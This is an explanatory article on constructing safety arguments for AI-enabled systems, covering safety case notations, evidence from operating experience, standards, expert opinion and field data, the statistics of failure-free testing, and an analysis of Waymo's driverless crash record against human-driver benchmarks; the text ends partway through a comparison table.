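# Building a safety argument for an AI-enabled system from operating experience, standards, expert opinion and field data

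## What is a safety argument, and where does its evidence come from?

A safety argument is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Engineers also call it a safety case, or an assurance case, which can also cover other properties such as security. Companies write safety arguments for reactors, railway signalling, aircraft and infusion pumps, and now for vehicles and medical devices that contain machine-learned parts. A regulator, a customer or the company's own management reads the argument to decide whether the system may go into use. It includes evidence such as test reports and certificates, along with the reasons why that evidence, taken together, supports the conclusion that the system is safe enough.

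Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, as Habli, Hawkins and colleagues recount in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). Offshore oil, the railways and, most recently, high-rise housing adopted them after their own disasters. Under this kind of regulation, the authority sets the goal, and the developer, who knows the technology better, chooses how to meet it and has to show that the chosen approach is sufficient. Habli and colleagues admit that industries adopted safety cases because they looked sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work.

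Whoever claims that a system is safe carries the burden of proof. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) states a strict version of this rule, under which a system counts as unsafe unless someone argues convincingly that it is safe. For example, a factory that reports no injuries from its vehicles but keeps no record of near misses or hours driven has not shown that the vehicles are safe.

### A pedestrian detector on a factory vehicle

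In this invented example, a driverless tug pulls trolleys of parts through an assembly hall where people also walk. A camera feeds images to a neural network that detects pedestrians, and the tug brakes when the network detects one ahead. The manufacturer's safety argument might look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The tug is adequately safe for people on foot in Hall A, at up to 6 km/h |
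| Argument | Show that the tug nearly always detects a person in its path, that it then stops in time, and that a backup limits the harm when detection fails |
| Sub-claims | The detector misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 10,000 encounters; the tug stops within 4 metres of a detection; the bumper cuts the drive before contact can injure anyone |
| Evidence | Detector trials in Hall A; brake tests with full trolleys; measurements of force at the bumper |
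| Assumptions | The speed limiter works, the floor is dry, and visitors wear the same bright vests as staff |

A claim must be either true or false. "The detector is robust" is too vague to be a claim until it specifies what the detector is robust against and how often it may fail. The unit of the failure rate also matters. If people cross the tug's path 200 times a day, a detector that misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 encounters will miss somebody about every 50 days. The detector alone therefore cannot support the top claim, so the argument also includes the bumper. In a position paper, Bloomfield and Rushby argue more generally that assurance work has drifted from the safe use of AI towards "safe AI" and should return to engineering the whole system.

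"Adequately safe" is still a loose phrase. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) uses documents to define the loose terms in the top claim for an insulin pump. The design document specifies the pump, the user's guide defines routine use, and a guidance document defines "adequately safe" to mean that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. After defining the terms, he splits the claim into one sub-claim per hazard: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection.

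Hawkins writes the top claim down to find out whether it holds. But the official review of the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006, found that the aircraft's safety case was essentially a paperwork exercise and missed the key dangers. Critics such as the engineer Nancy Leveson suspect that the method encourages this, because authors start from the conclusion they want to reach. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from a British professional network for safety engineers, offers a partial remedy, which is that authors should change the argument or the claim to account for counter-evidence rather than leave it out. If trials show that the tug fails to detect people who are kneeling, the manufacturer can add a low-mounted sensor or withdraw the claim for shifts when fitters work on the floor.

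### The two common notations

A real argument can contain hundreds of claims, and gaps are hard to spot in long prose, so most authors draw the argument as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, each claim is a rectangle called a goal. Arrows lead down from a goal to the sub-goals that support it, and eventually to circles, called solutions, that refer to evidence. A parallelogram between the levels gives the strategy, such as "argue over each hazard". Context, assumptions and justifications are attached at the side, and a small diamond marks a goal that nobody has supported yet. In the tug example, the hall and the speed limit would be context. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, stress that a safety argument holds only while its context holds.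 If the tug moves to Hall B, the diagram looks the same, but the conclusion no longer follows.

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), developed by the British safety consultancy Adelard, has fewer kinds of box. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* describes three: claims, references to evidence such as a hardware reliability report, and arguments that connect the evidence to the claims. Writers can leave out the argument box when the connection is obvious to the intended reader.

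CAE also has a few standard steps, which its developers drew from real safety cases. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) lists one called substitution, which turns a claim about one object into a claim about an equivalent object. An example is "The previous tug was safe in this hall, and the new one is equivalent, so the new one is safe here too." Almost all the risk of error comes from the claim that the two tugs are equivalent.

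Both notations go back to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s described how people argue when they cannot prove their conclusion outright. Toulmin called the facts data and the reason that connects them to the claim a warrant. For the tug, the trial results are data. The warrant is that the trials resemble an ordinary shift, and it needs its own support, which Toulmin called backing. A diagram can easily leave out the warrant, because an arrow from evidence to claim looks complete without it. Yet the warrant is usually the part in doubt when a manufacturer uses evidence from another vehicle or site.

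### Why machine learning weakens the usual argument

For conventional software, engineers have a fair idea of what a good argument must contain. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, drew five principles out of existing standards and good practice. In plain words:

1. Engineers define safety requirements that address what the software could contribute to each hazard.
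2. They keep the intent of those requirements intact while breaking them down into a detailed design.
3. They show that the finished software satisfies the requirements.
4. They look for hazardous behaviour that the software itself might introduce, and deal with it.
5. They build up as much confidence in all this as the software's share of the risk calls for.

With machine learning, engineers can still work out that a missed pedestrian is dangerous and set a limit on misses. But they can't turn that requirement into a detailed specification for the detector, because nobody can specify what a person looks like in pixel values, and a single high-definition frame has more than six million of them. Developers therefore replace the detailed specification with example data, as Paterson and colleagues put it, and the network learns from the examples. The data set then serves as the specification,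 and it is always incomplete. If no training picture contains a worker kneeling behind a trolley, that case was lost from the requirement "detect people" between the hazard analysis and the design, and a reviewer won't find the omission by reading the training code, even line by line.

Showing that the software satisfies its requirements also gets harder. Training produces a function that approximates the right answer, and an open environment has too many possible scenes to list, so some errors remain in every detector. The claim has to be about how often these errors occur and in what circumstances. Testing can support such a claim, but demonstrating a very low failure rate takes more failure-free operation than most developers can accumulate.

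The errors also come in kinds that are easy to overlook. In an example from Paterson and colleagues, a road-sign detector can miss a stop sign, so that the car enters a junction at speed. It can confuse a 30 mph sign with a 60 mph one. It can also read a sign correctly but get its location wrong, so that the car brakes on a motorway for an instruction meant only for traffic that is leaving. An engineer would look for each of these errors in a different way, and none of them appears in a design document. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that testing is never enough by itself, and that one must also know how a system works, how it fails, and why it has the critical properties it needs. Much of that knowledge does not exist for a trained network.

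When a manufacturer retrains its detector to catch kneeling workers, its existing trial results are for a detector it no longer uses. A product may also rely on a model that another company maintains and updates without notice. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists such changes among the main reasons why the traditional safety argument fails. The paper is mainly about generative and agentic AI. One problem it describes, that new capabilities become apparent only after training, hardly applies to a pedestrian detector with fixed weights, but the dependence on data and the problem of updates do apply.

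All of these problems make it harder to match confidence to risk. Software standards commonly ask for a more rigorous process where the risk is higher, and decades of practice support this approach. Machine learning has no comparable practice yet, so it is much less clear how much a rigorous training process improves safety. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) similarly find gaps between the assurance available for autonomous AI-based systems and the integrity that conventional safety-critical systems achieve. They look for the causes in the sources of uncertainty within the assurance arguments. They propose extending the conventional methods and combining them in a single framework, but expect this only to "go some way" towards reducing the gaps.

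### The four sources

When tests of the detector are inconclusive, the manufacturer needs other evidence, which can come from four main sources.

Operating experience is the record of past use of this system, an earlier version or a similar one. Suppose twenty tugs of the previous model have worked for three years without hitting anyone. That record can show that serious failures are rare, if somebody counted the operating hours and would have noticed a collision.

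Field data are measurements and incident records from a system in real use, including supervised trials. For example, the new tug might log every emergency stop and near miss during its first six weeks, while an attendant walks beside it. Field data overlap with operating experience, since good operating experience consists largely of saved field data. But field data can show how and where a system fails well before a long operating record exists.

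Standards record what an industry has agreed is good practice. A certificate of conformance can show that the developer took certain precautions and looked for certain hazards, but it doesn't measure how often this detector misses people.

Expert opinion covers questions on which nobody has data. A safety engineer who knows assembly halls may be able to estimate how often fitters kneel in the traffic lane, or may name a hazard that the designers never considered. But experts can be quite wrong and sound as sure as when they are right.

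### Direct and indirect evidence

Direct evidence concerns the behaviour of the system that the safety argument is about. Indirect evidence concerns the process that produced the system, or the behaviour of similar systems. *A direct path to dependable software* argues for direct evidence. Developers have mostly argued that they followed practices believed to yield dependable software, and such an argument is only as good as the practices. Direct evidence that the software meets its claims doesn't depend on them.

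Much of the published method for AI components still concerns the development process. Paterson and colleagues set out AMLAS, a six-stage method that runs from scoping and requirements through data, training and verification to deployment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking in cars, and a full pass through AMLAS produces 34 items of evidence. Some are direct, such as test results for the trained model, while others record how the developers chose their data and requirements. These records are also useful, because a test result means little to someone who cannot find out where the test images came from.

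Indirect evidence can be stronger than direct evidence. A trial of 500 encounters with the new tug is direct, but it provides almost no evidence about a miss rate of 1 in 10,000. Three years of records from a nearly identical tug are indirect but may provide more. In *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, Hawkins and Kelly judge each item by the claim it has to support. They ask whether that type of evidence could support the claim, whether the particular item does, and whether the way it was produced is trustworthy. They give field experience a limited role because it can reveal errors in what the software does, but may not reveal all of them, and may come from a setting that differs from the target. They give it no role in supporting a claim that engineers broke the requirements down correctly.

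They also separate primary evidence, which supports the safety claim itself, from backing evidence, which gives reason to believe the primary evidence. A light-meter survey of Hall A is backing evidence. If the detector trials took place in another hall, the survey may make their results usable for Hall A, though it doesn't itself show that the tug is safe.

### Target and analogous domains

The target domain is the use and conditions that the safety claim covers, which here are the tug's use in Hall A among its usual staff. An analogous domain is a different use, site or industry whose experience someone offers as relevant, such as another plant of the same company, a hospital where similar tugs carry linen, or the public road.

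The distinction between direct and indirect evidence concerns which system the evidence describes, while this one concerns where and how people used it. Evidence can match in one respect and not the other. Records of this model of tug in a hospital corridor cover the right machine in a different setting, while records from Hall A cover the right setting but an older tug. Data from a car's pedestrian detector differ in both respects, since people on a road mostly stand upright, while people in an assembly hall bend, kneel and step out from behind racks.

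Borrowing of this kind is hard to avoid. According to *Safety in AI Systems*, from KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, people generally consider assurance cases suitable for technologies that don't yet have enough experience in safety-critical use. So a careful argument is most needed when the technology has little record in the target domain. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group says that anyone who borrows evidence should justify any difference between the basis of the evidence and the context of the claim. The manufacturer has the burden of proof, so it must show that the hospital corridor is similar enough to the setting the evidence came from.

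### Where the sources fit among claims, arguments and evidence

Lee and colleagues, mostly at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reviewed 112 studies and sorted the contents of AI safety cases into types. A claim can be that a system is safe outright, safe by comparison with another system, safe within set limits, or safe because there is something it cannot do. The tug's claim is of the third type because it is limited to a particular hall and speed. They group evidence into seven families: empirical tests, benchmark comparisons, quantitative risk models, expert judgement, formal proof, operational and field data, and mechanistic evidence about the inner workings of a model. The types overlap by design.

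Expert opinion is its own family of evidence, while field data and the operating experience of the same system both belong to the operational family. Both families appear less often in the literature than tests. The mapping lists about forty studies that explicitly use test evidence, eighteen that use expert judgement and seventeen that use operational or field data. At most a tenth of the studies link their claims to monitoring of the system in service.

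Standards are not among the seven families. Lee and colleagues treat conformance as a type of argument, which they call guideline-based. Its first premise is that the system follows the framework, and its second is that no system that follows the framework poses an unacceptable risk. It concludes that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk. The logic is valid, but a certificate supports only the first premise. The second is a claim about every system the framework covers, and it needs evidence from another source.

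A safety argument can draw on experience with a different system by analogy. Lee and colleagues give the example of a new diagnostic tool that has the same model architecture and data checks as one that hospitals have used safely for two years. Only the interface differs, so the manufacturer infers that the new tool is safe. Lee and colleagues warn that such analogies weaken as the systems or their settings diverge. Even when two systems are this similar, a sceptic would want to know more about the interface, because a doctor could misread the result there.

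## How much operation without failure shows that a system is safe?

A trial of 500 encounters with no misses is very weak evidence that the tug's detector misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 10,000. A detector that misses 1 in 10,000 would pass such a trial about 95% of the time, but one that misses 1 in 1,000 would pass about 61% of the time.

### The 3/p rule

Let p be the probability of failure on each demand, meaning each occasion on which the system has to act. If the demands are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a developer needs a clean run so long that a system failing at rate p would manage it only 5% of the time:

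(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is −2.996 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

A claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 demands therefore needs about 3,000 demands without a failure. The tug's claim needs 30,000 clean encounters, or 150 days at 200 crossings a day, while the 500 clean encounters support only a claim of fewer than about 1 miss in 167. The same rule works per hour or per mile. Civil aviation requires less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours from some systems, and demonstrating that takes about 3 billion clean hours, or about 342,000 years for a single aircraft flying continuously.

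*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same formula to American roads, which had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet of autonomous vehicles would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that such vehicles do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

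*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence means that if the failure rate were above the bound, a run this long without failure would happen at most 5% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that the claim is true. A fleet that only just met the target, being exactly as safe as human drivers, would average three deaths in 275 million miles, so it would nearly always fail the test. A fleet ten times safer would pass about 74% of the time.

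If one failure occurs, the developer needs enough operation that a system with failure rate p would have only a 5% chance of failing at most once. This takes about 4.74/p. One death raises the required road distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | With no failures | With one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 failure in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands | 4,740 demands |
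| Below 1 miss in 10,000 encounters | 30,000 encounters | 47,400 encounters |
| Below 1 failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours | 4.74 billion hours |
| Below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 435 million miles |
| Below 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 6.2 million miles |
| Below 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles | 2.5 million miles |

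Strictly, the right-hand column applies only to a developer who fixed that distance in advance. If the developer planned to stop after 275 million miles without a death, and extends the test to 435 million miles only because someone died, a fleet with the same death rate as human drivers has two chances to pass. This raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

### The arguments of 1993

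The aviation target prompted two papers in 1993 that are still central to the debate. In one, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA examined the ways engineers might hope to shorten the test.

Testing more copies at once shortens the wait for a failure only in proportion to their number. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight runs for about 1.14 million years, on average, before it fails. With 10,000 copies on test, the average wait for the first failure is still 114 years.

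Developers could also use a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the bugs they have already fixed. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.0008 as the programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

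Testing faster than real time can work for systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 1.3 years. But a flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so there is little room to speed up its tests.

The remaining option is redundancy. Suppose three separately written programs vote once a second, and each fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the voting system fails about once in 100 million hours. If they don't, its probability of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100. Confirming independence would also take too long. If joint failures occurred once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal none, and anyone who then assumed independence could underestimate the failure rate by a factor of 300. When the computer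 scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Likewise, if the tug's manufacturer adds a second neural network, it can't multiply the two miss rates together unless it has evidence that the networks miss different people.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, started from a clean record and asked how long it was likely to continue. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with beliefs about the unknown failure rate and updates them with the data. An assessor who starts with no knowledge and then sees t₀ hours without a failure should give the system this chance of running t more hours without one:

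t₀ / (t₀ + t)

With no other evidence, a system that has run for some period without failure has an even chance of running for an equally long period without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 91% chance of surviving another 100 hours, an even chance of surviving another 1,000, and a 10% chance of surviving another 9,000. On this evidence alone, a fleet of twenty tugs that has worked for three years without hitting anyone has an even chance of doing so for another three years.

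The same starting point gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/t₀, so the two approaches give the same number. One can object that no assessor is completely ignorant. Littlewood and Strigini accept that people may quibble over how to represent ignorance, but the gap they describe is several orders of magnitude. If the target is a median of a million hours before failure and the test lasts 1,000 hours, the assessor must already more or less believe that the system meets the target when the test begins.

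A good development process does not justify that belief, even if all ten of a company's earlier products met such a target. An assessor who knows nothing else should give the next product a 1 in 12 chance of missing it, which is far too much doubt for an aircraft. Prior confidence is more useful for less extreme claims. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which strong prior confidence cuts the 275 million miles to 69 million and weak prior confidence raises them to 476 million.

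Later writers often credited the 1993 paper with a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini rejected that reading in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), because the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it. Their paper did mention a British nuclear guideline under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs a lower failure rate has to achieve it with separate safety mechanisms. The tug's bumper is a small-scale example of such a mechanism, and it lets the manufacturer make a claim about the detector that 150 days of trials can test.

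### What the rule assumes

The 3/p rule holds if the system and the conditions stay the same, the trials are independent and somebody notices every failure. These assumptions can fail for any system, but they are especially hard to meet for AI systems.

Updates are the biggest problem for evidence from failure-free operation. Developers of autonomous vehicles keep retraining them while the test miles accumulate, and strictly speaking the count starts again with each new version. Zhao and colleagues offer a partial answer: if a simple backup without machine learning prevents most accidents, the failure rate of the whole vehicle may stay roughly constant while the learned part changes. They call this a first approximation, since retraining the network also changes which errors the backup has to catch. A serious failure makes the problem worse. After a death, a developer that leaves the vehicle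 unchanged needs the 435 million miles. If it redesigns the vehicle instead, the earlier miles may no longer count, and a bad fix can make the vehicle less safe.

A change of conditions affects conventional software too, and Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. With a learned detector, engineers also struggle to tell which changes matter. Darker overalls or a reflective floor may have no effect or may double the miss rate.

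Whether trials are independent depends on what the developer counts as a trial. If each of the 500 encounters lasts five seconds and the camera takes 30 pictures a second, the manufacturer has 75,000 images but only 500 trials, because consecutive pictures of the same person are nearly identical. There may be fewer than 500 independent trials if the same dozen fitters walk past every day.

Unnoticed failures are a particular problem for perception. When the detector misses a person who then steps aside, it logs an empty lane. If observers catch only half of the misses, the manufacturer needs 6/p encounters without an observed miss instead of 3/p. A detector with fixed weights, working in one hall beside an alert attendant, comes fairly close to meeting the four assumptions, unlike a fleet of cars that gets new software every month and keeps entering new cities.

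### Counting more frequent harms

Comparing the vehicle with human drivers on events more common than deaths reduces the mileage needed. A fleet can show that it is no worse than the human average by driving 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash. But no large fleet will drive that far without any reported injuries or crashes, and most developers want to show that their vehicles are better than human drivers. According to Kalra and Paddock, a vehicle that really is 20% better needs 161 million miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating that improvement for injuries, 65 million for crashes and 11 billion for deaths. A large commercial fleet can drive enough miles for the injury and crash comparisons.

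But an injury rate does not by itself establish a death rate. On American roads there were about 70 reported injuries for every death, and the ratio could be different for automated cars. A car that avoids nearly every minor collision but occasionally fails to see a pedestrian at full speed would have a low injury rate but a high death rate. Extending a claim about injuries to deaths therefore requires evidence about how severe the failures are.

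The human baseline is also uncertain. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported, so a company that records every minor collision is comparing its full count with an incomplete one. The human death rate also fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. That rate includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile, so a comparison with cars alone would set a stricter target.

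### Scenario tests and simulation

Most test miles are uneventful, so developers prefer to stage difficult situations on a track or in a simulator. Many decide when to stop testing by coverage, the share of listed scenario types they have tried. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* that full coverage still leaves the remaining risk unknown. They propose estimating the probability of failure in a scenario drawn at random from real use. With staged tests, this means multiplying the failure rate in each scenario type by how often that type occurs in real use, then adding the results.

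Suppose the tug's detector misses 1 in 10,000 people who are upright and 1 in 100 who are kneeling. If 1% of the people it meets are kneeling, it misses about 2 people in 10,000 overall. If 5% are kneeling, it misses about 6. For its staged tests to support the claim, the manufacturer therefore has to survey how people move about Hall A and repeat the survey when the work changes.

Staged tests aren't always better at finding faults either. Suppose a fault shows up in only one of 20 scenario types, and a developer gives each type 5% of the tests. Staged testing then tests that type five times as often as ordinary driving would if it makes up 1% of real use, but only a twelfth as often if it makes up 60%. Some faults also matter much less than others. For example, fixing one that would surface once in 5,000 years hardly changes the risk.

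Simulation makes it practical to run huge numbers of tests. Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini noted that when computing is cheap, the main question becomes whether one can trust the test equipment and the check that decides if a run has failed. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), writing for Adelard, list the strengths of simulators, such as staging accidents without danger and repeating them exactly. They also list flaws that simulators can have, including blocky images, pedestrians who move impossibly fast, and no jolts from a bumpy surface.

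The 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues proposes a test of a simulator's realism and illustrates it with invented numbers. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The developer wants 95% confidence that the two underlying rates differ by less than two percentage points. The calculation gives only 83% confidence, so the simulator fails. After improvements, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%) and just passes. The developer then runs 50,000 simulations and gets a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from about 2.7% to 3.0%.

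That narrow interval applies only to the simulator. The road result of 3.4% lies outside it, and with only 500 road scenarios the true road rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8% to 5%. A tolerance of two percentage points is also useless for rare failures. If the claimed rate is 1 miss in 10,000, 500 real encounters will probably contain no misses, and a simulator that never produces one will appear to match perfectly. Checking the simulator directly at that failure rate would take about as many real encounters as the manufacturer hoped to avoid by using it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the problem with rare failures and say that trust in a simulator must also rest on the quality of its physical models and of its development. They leave how to combine that evidence with the test results to future work.

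## What do the records of deployed AI systems show, and what can distort them?

Waymo runs taxis in several American cities, and by the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That is well beyond the 161 million miles that Kalra and Paddock thought a fleet would need to demonstrate a 20% reduction in injuries. No other developer of driverless cars has published as full a record.

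### Waymo's crash record

The most detailed analysis in a journal, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, covers the first 56.7 million of those miles, up to January 2025. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) took Waymo's crashes from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required since 2021, and the mileage from the company. They calculated the human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers, from police-reported crashes and state estimates of miles driven. They included only the types of vehicle, road and place that matched Waymo's operations, so they left out freeways.

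The study compared rates of three kinds of crash: those with any reported injury, those that set off an airbag, and those with a suspected serious injury or a death. Waymo's rate was significantly lower for all three. The study also sorted the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, with 96% fewer injury crashes (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer airbag crashes (76% to 98%). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists also fell significantly. Waymo did not do significantly worse in any of the eleven types, although at this mileage a moderately worse rate for a rare type of crash could easily go undetected.

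Waymo's safety page now applies the same method to all 271.3 million miles. Its percentages imply roughly these counts.

| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |

Chance can't explain differences this large, even for serious crashes, of which there were only three. A fleet that has had three could plausibly average up to about nine over that distance, which would still be 85% fewer than human drivers. The exact percentage is less certain. The reduction was 92% at 170.7 million miles and, according to Waymo (2026), 94% at 220 million. Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get one in time. If two of those cases were later classified as serious,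 the 95% reduction would fall to 91%.

It is still unclear whether Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, gives figures for human drivers in four urban areas where Waymo operates. Excluding freeways, 4,895 drivers were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, about six of Waymo's cars would have been in a fatal crash by June 2026. If the true number were zero or one, the difference would be statistically significant, but two or three could be luck. Waymo includes deaths in the serious category without listing them separately, and says it has not driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about them.

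The company also points out that its cars don't speed and that their software can't be drunk or distracted by a phone. It re-created fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, and its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These are reasonable grounds for expecting fewer deaths, but the simulation result depends on how realistic the simulator is.

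### Which crashes count

Until June 2025, Waymo had to report almost any contact that caused damage to NHTSA. In 41% of its reported crashes, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. But human drivers don't report roughly 60% of property-damage-only crashes and 32% of injury crashes to the police.

Teoh and colleagues dealt with this mismatch by reading the reports. They started with 1,692 records from all companies for 2021 to 2024, which came to 977 incidents after they removed duplicates. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, such as a parking-gate arm touching the car. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no costly sensors and no company name. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved a driverless Waymo.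 Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period, and human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. The comparison with human drivers depends heavily on the judgement about police reporting, which cut the 736 incidents to 159.

| Waymo crashes included | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every crash in the sample | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
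| Those a person would or might report | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Only those a person would clearly report | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

Teoh and colleagues chose the middle row, which counts every doubtful case against Waymo. As a check, they looked for mentions of the police in the reports, which appeared in 68% of the crashes they had coded as clearly reportable and 16% of those coded as not reportable. So their coding is roughly right, though some of the crashes they left out may belong in the count.

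In its own analysis, Waymo leaves its injury crash count unadjusted and raises the human rate, assuming that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. That figure is a national estimate, and the true share may vary by city. Without the correction, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 74% below the human rate, compared with 82% with it. Underreporting is much less of a problem for crashes in which an airbag deploys, because a deployed airbag is hard to overlook and expensive to replace. Waymo does not correct the human rate for these crashes, and the reduction is again 82%.

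The reporting rules also change. In June 2025, NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reporting, bringing it closer to the one police forces use. Raw incident counts could therefore have fallen that summer even if the cars drove exactly as before.

Another error is comparing a count of crashed vehicles with a count of crashes. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A fleet operator counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the right comparison is the rate for crashed vehicles. An analyst who uses the rate for crashes makes the fleet look about 1.8 times as bad as it is.

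Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, since police data don't count untouched vehicles either. This keeps the comparison fair, but it excludes some crashes that Waymo's cars may have contributed to. For example, if a Waymo taxi stops in a junction and two other cars collide while swerving around it, the crash doesn't count against Waymo. Someone writing a safety argument would want those cases as well, even though there is no human rate to compare them with.

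### Which human drivers

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. Streetsblog USA (2026), which covers transport from the side of pedestrians and cyclists, called that benchmark "way too low" when it reported the IIHS result. Teoh and colleagues make a similar point more cautiously, writing that a crash rate below that of human drivers doesn't by itself make a fleet "safe".

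Waymo replies that the average driver is the right comparison because it is asking how its cars change the present level of harm. It has compared its software with a model of a sober driver who is watching the hazard, but only in individual conflicts. Calculating a crash rate for such drivers would require knowing how many miles people drive sober and attentive, which nobody records. The company also says that a claim to be "safe enough" rests on its safety case, and that the crash record is a check on that case after deployment.

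The size of the difference makes this less of a concern for Waymo. If careful drivers had half the average injury crash rate, Waymo would still have about 64% fewer injury crashes than they do. To match Waymo, careful drivers would need a rate less than a fifth of the average. A developer whose cars were only 20% better than average could not make this argument, because its cars would have more injury crashes than drivers with half the average rate.

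Some studies compare AI systems with better-than-average groups of human drivers. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall population and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer cars explain little of the gap. Claims also come closer to measuring fault than Waymo's crash counts, which include crashes regardless of who caused them.

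*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared the crash rates of driverless cars with those of human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's rate was lower than the human drivers' over about a million miles, while the rate for General Motors' Cruise was significantly higher over about three quarters of a million miles. Waymo objects that no public source gives ride-hail drivers' crashes and mileage across a wide range of outcomes, so outsiders can't verify such a baseline. Even so, the two companies had opposite results in the same city, which is a strong reason not to use Waymo's record as evidence about driverless cars in general.

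### Which roads and which cars

Crash risk varies widely within a single city. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe a driverless fleet that moved from testing to commercial service in San Francisco. It had tested in areas where human drivers crashed less often than the county average. After the launch, passengers took it to denser areas, and the human crash rate for its new mix of streets was over 30% above that average. Waymo therefore weights the human benchmark by how much its cars drive in each part of a city.

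That weighting is probably fairer than a plain average, but it has a large effect. A rough way to test it is to compare Waymo's benchmarks with the rates in the IIHS study, which covers whole urban areas and slightly different years. All figures are injury crashes per million miles driven by humans.

| City | Waymo's benchmark | The same without the 32% correction | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
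| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
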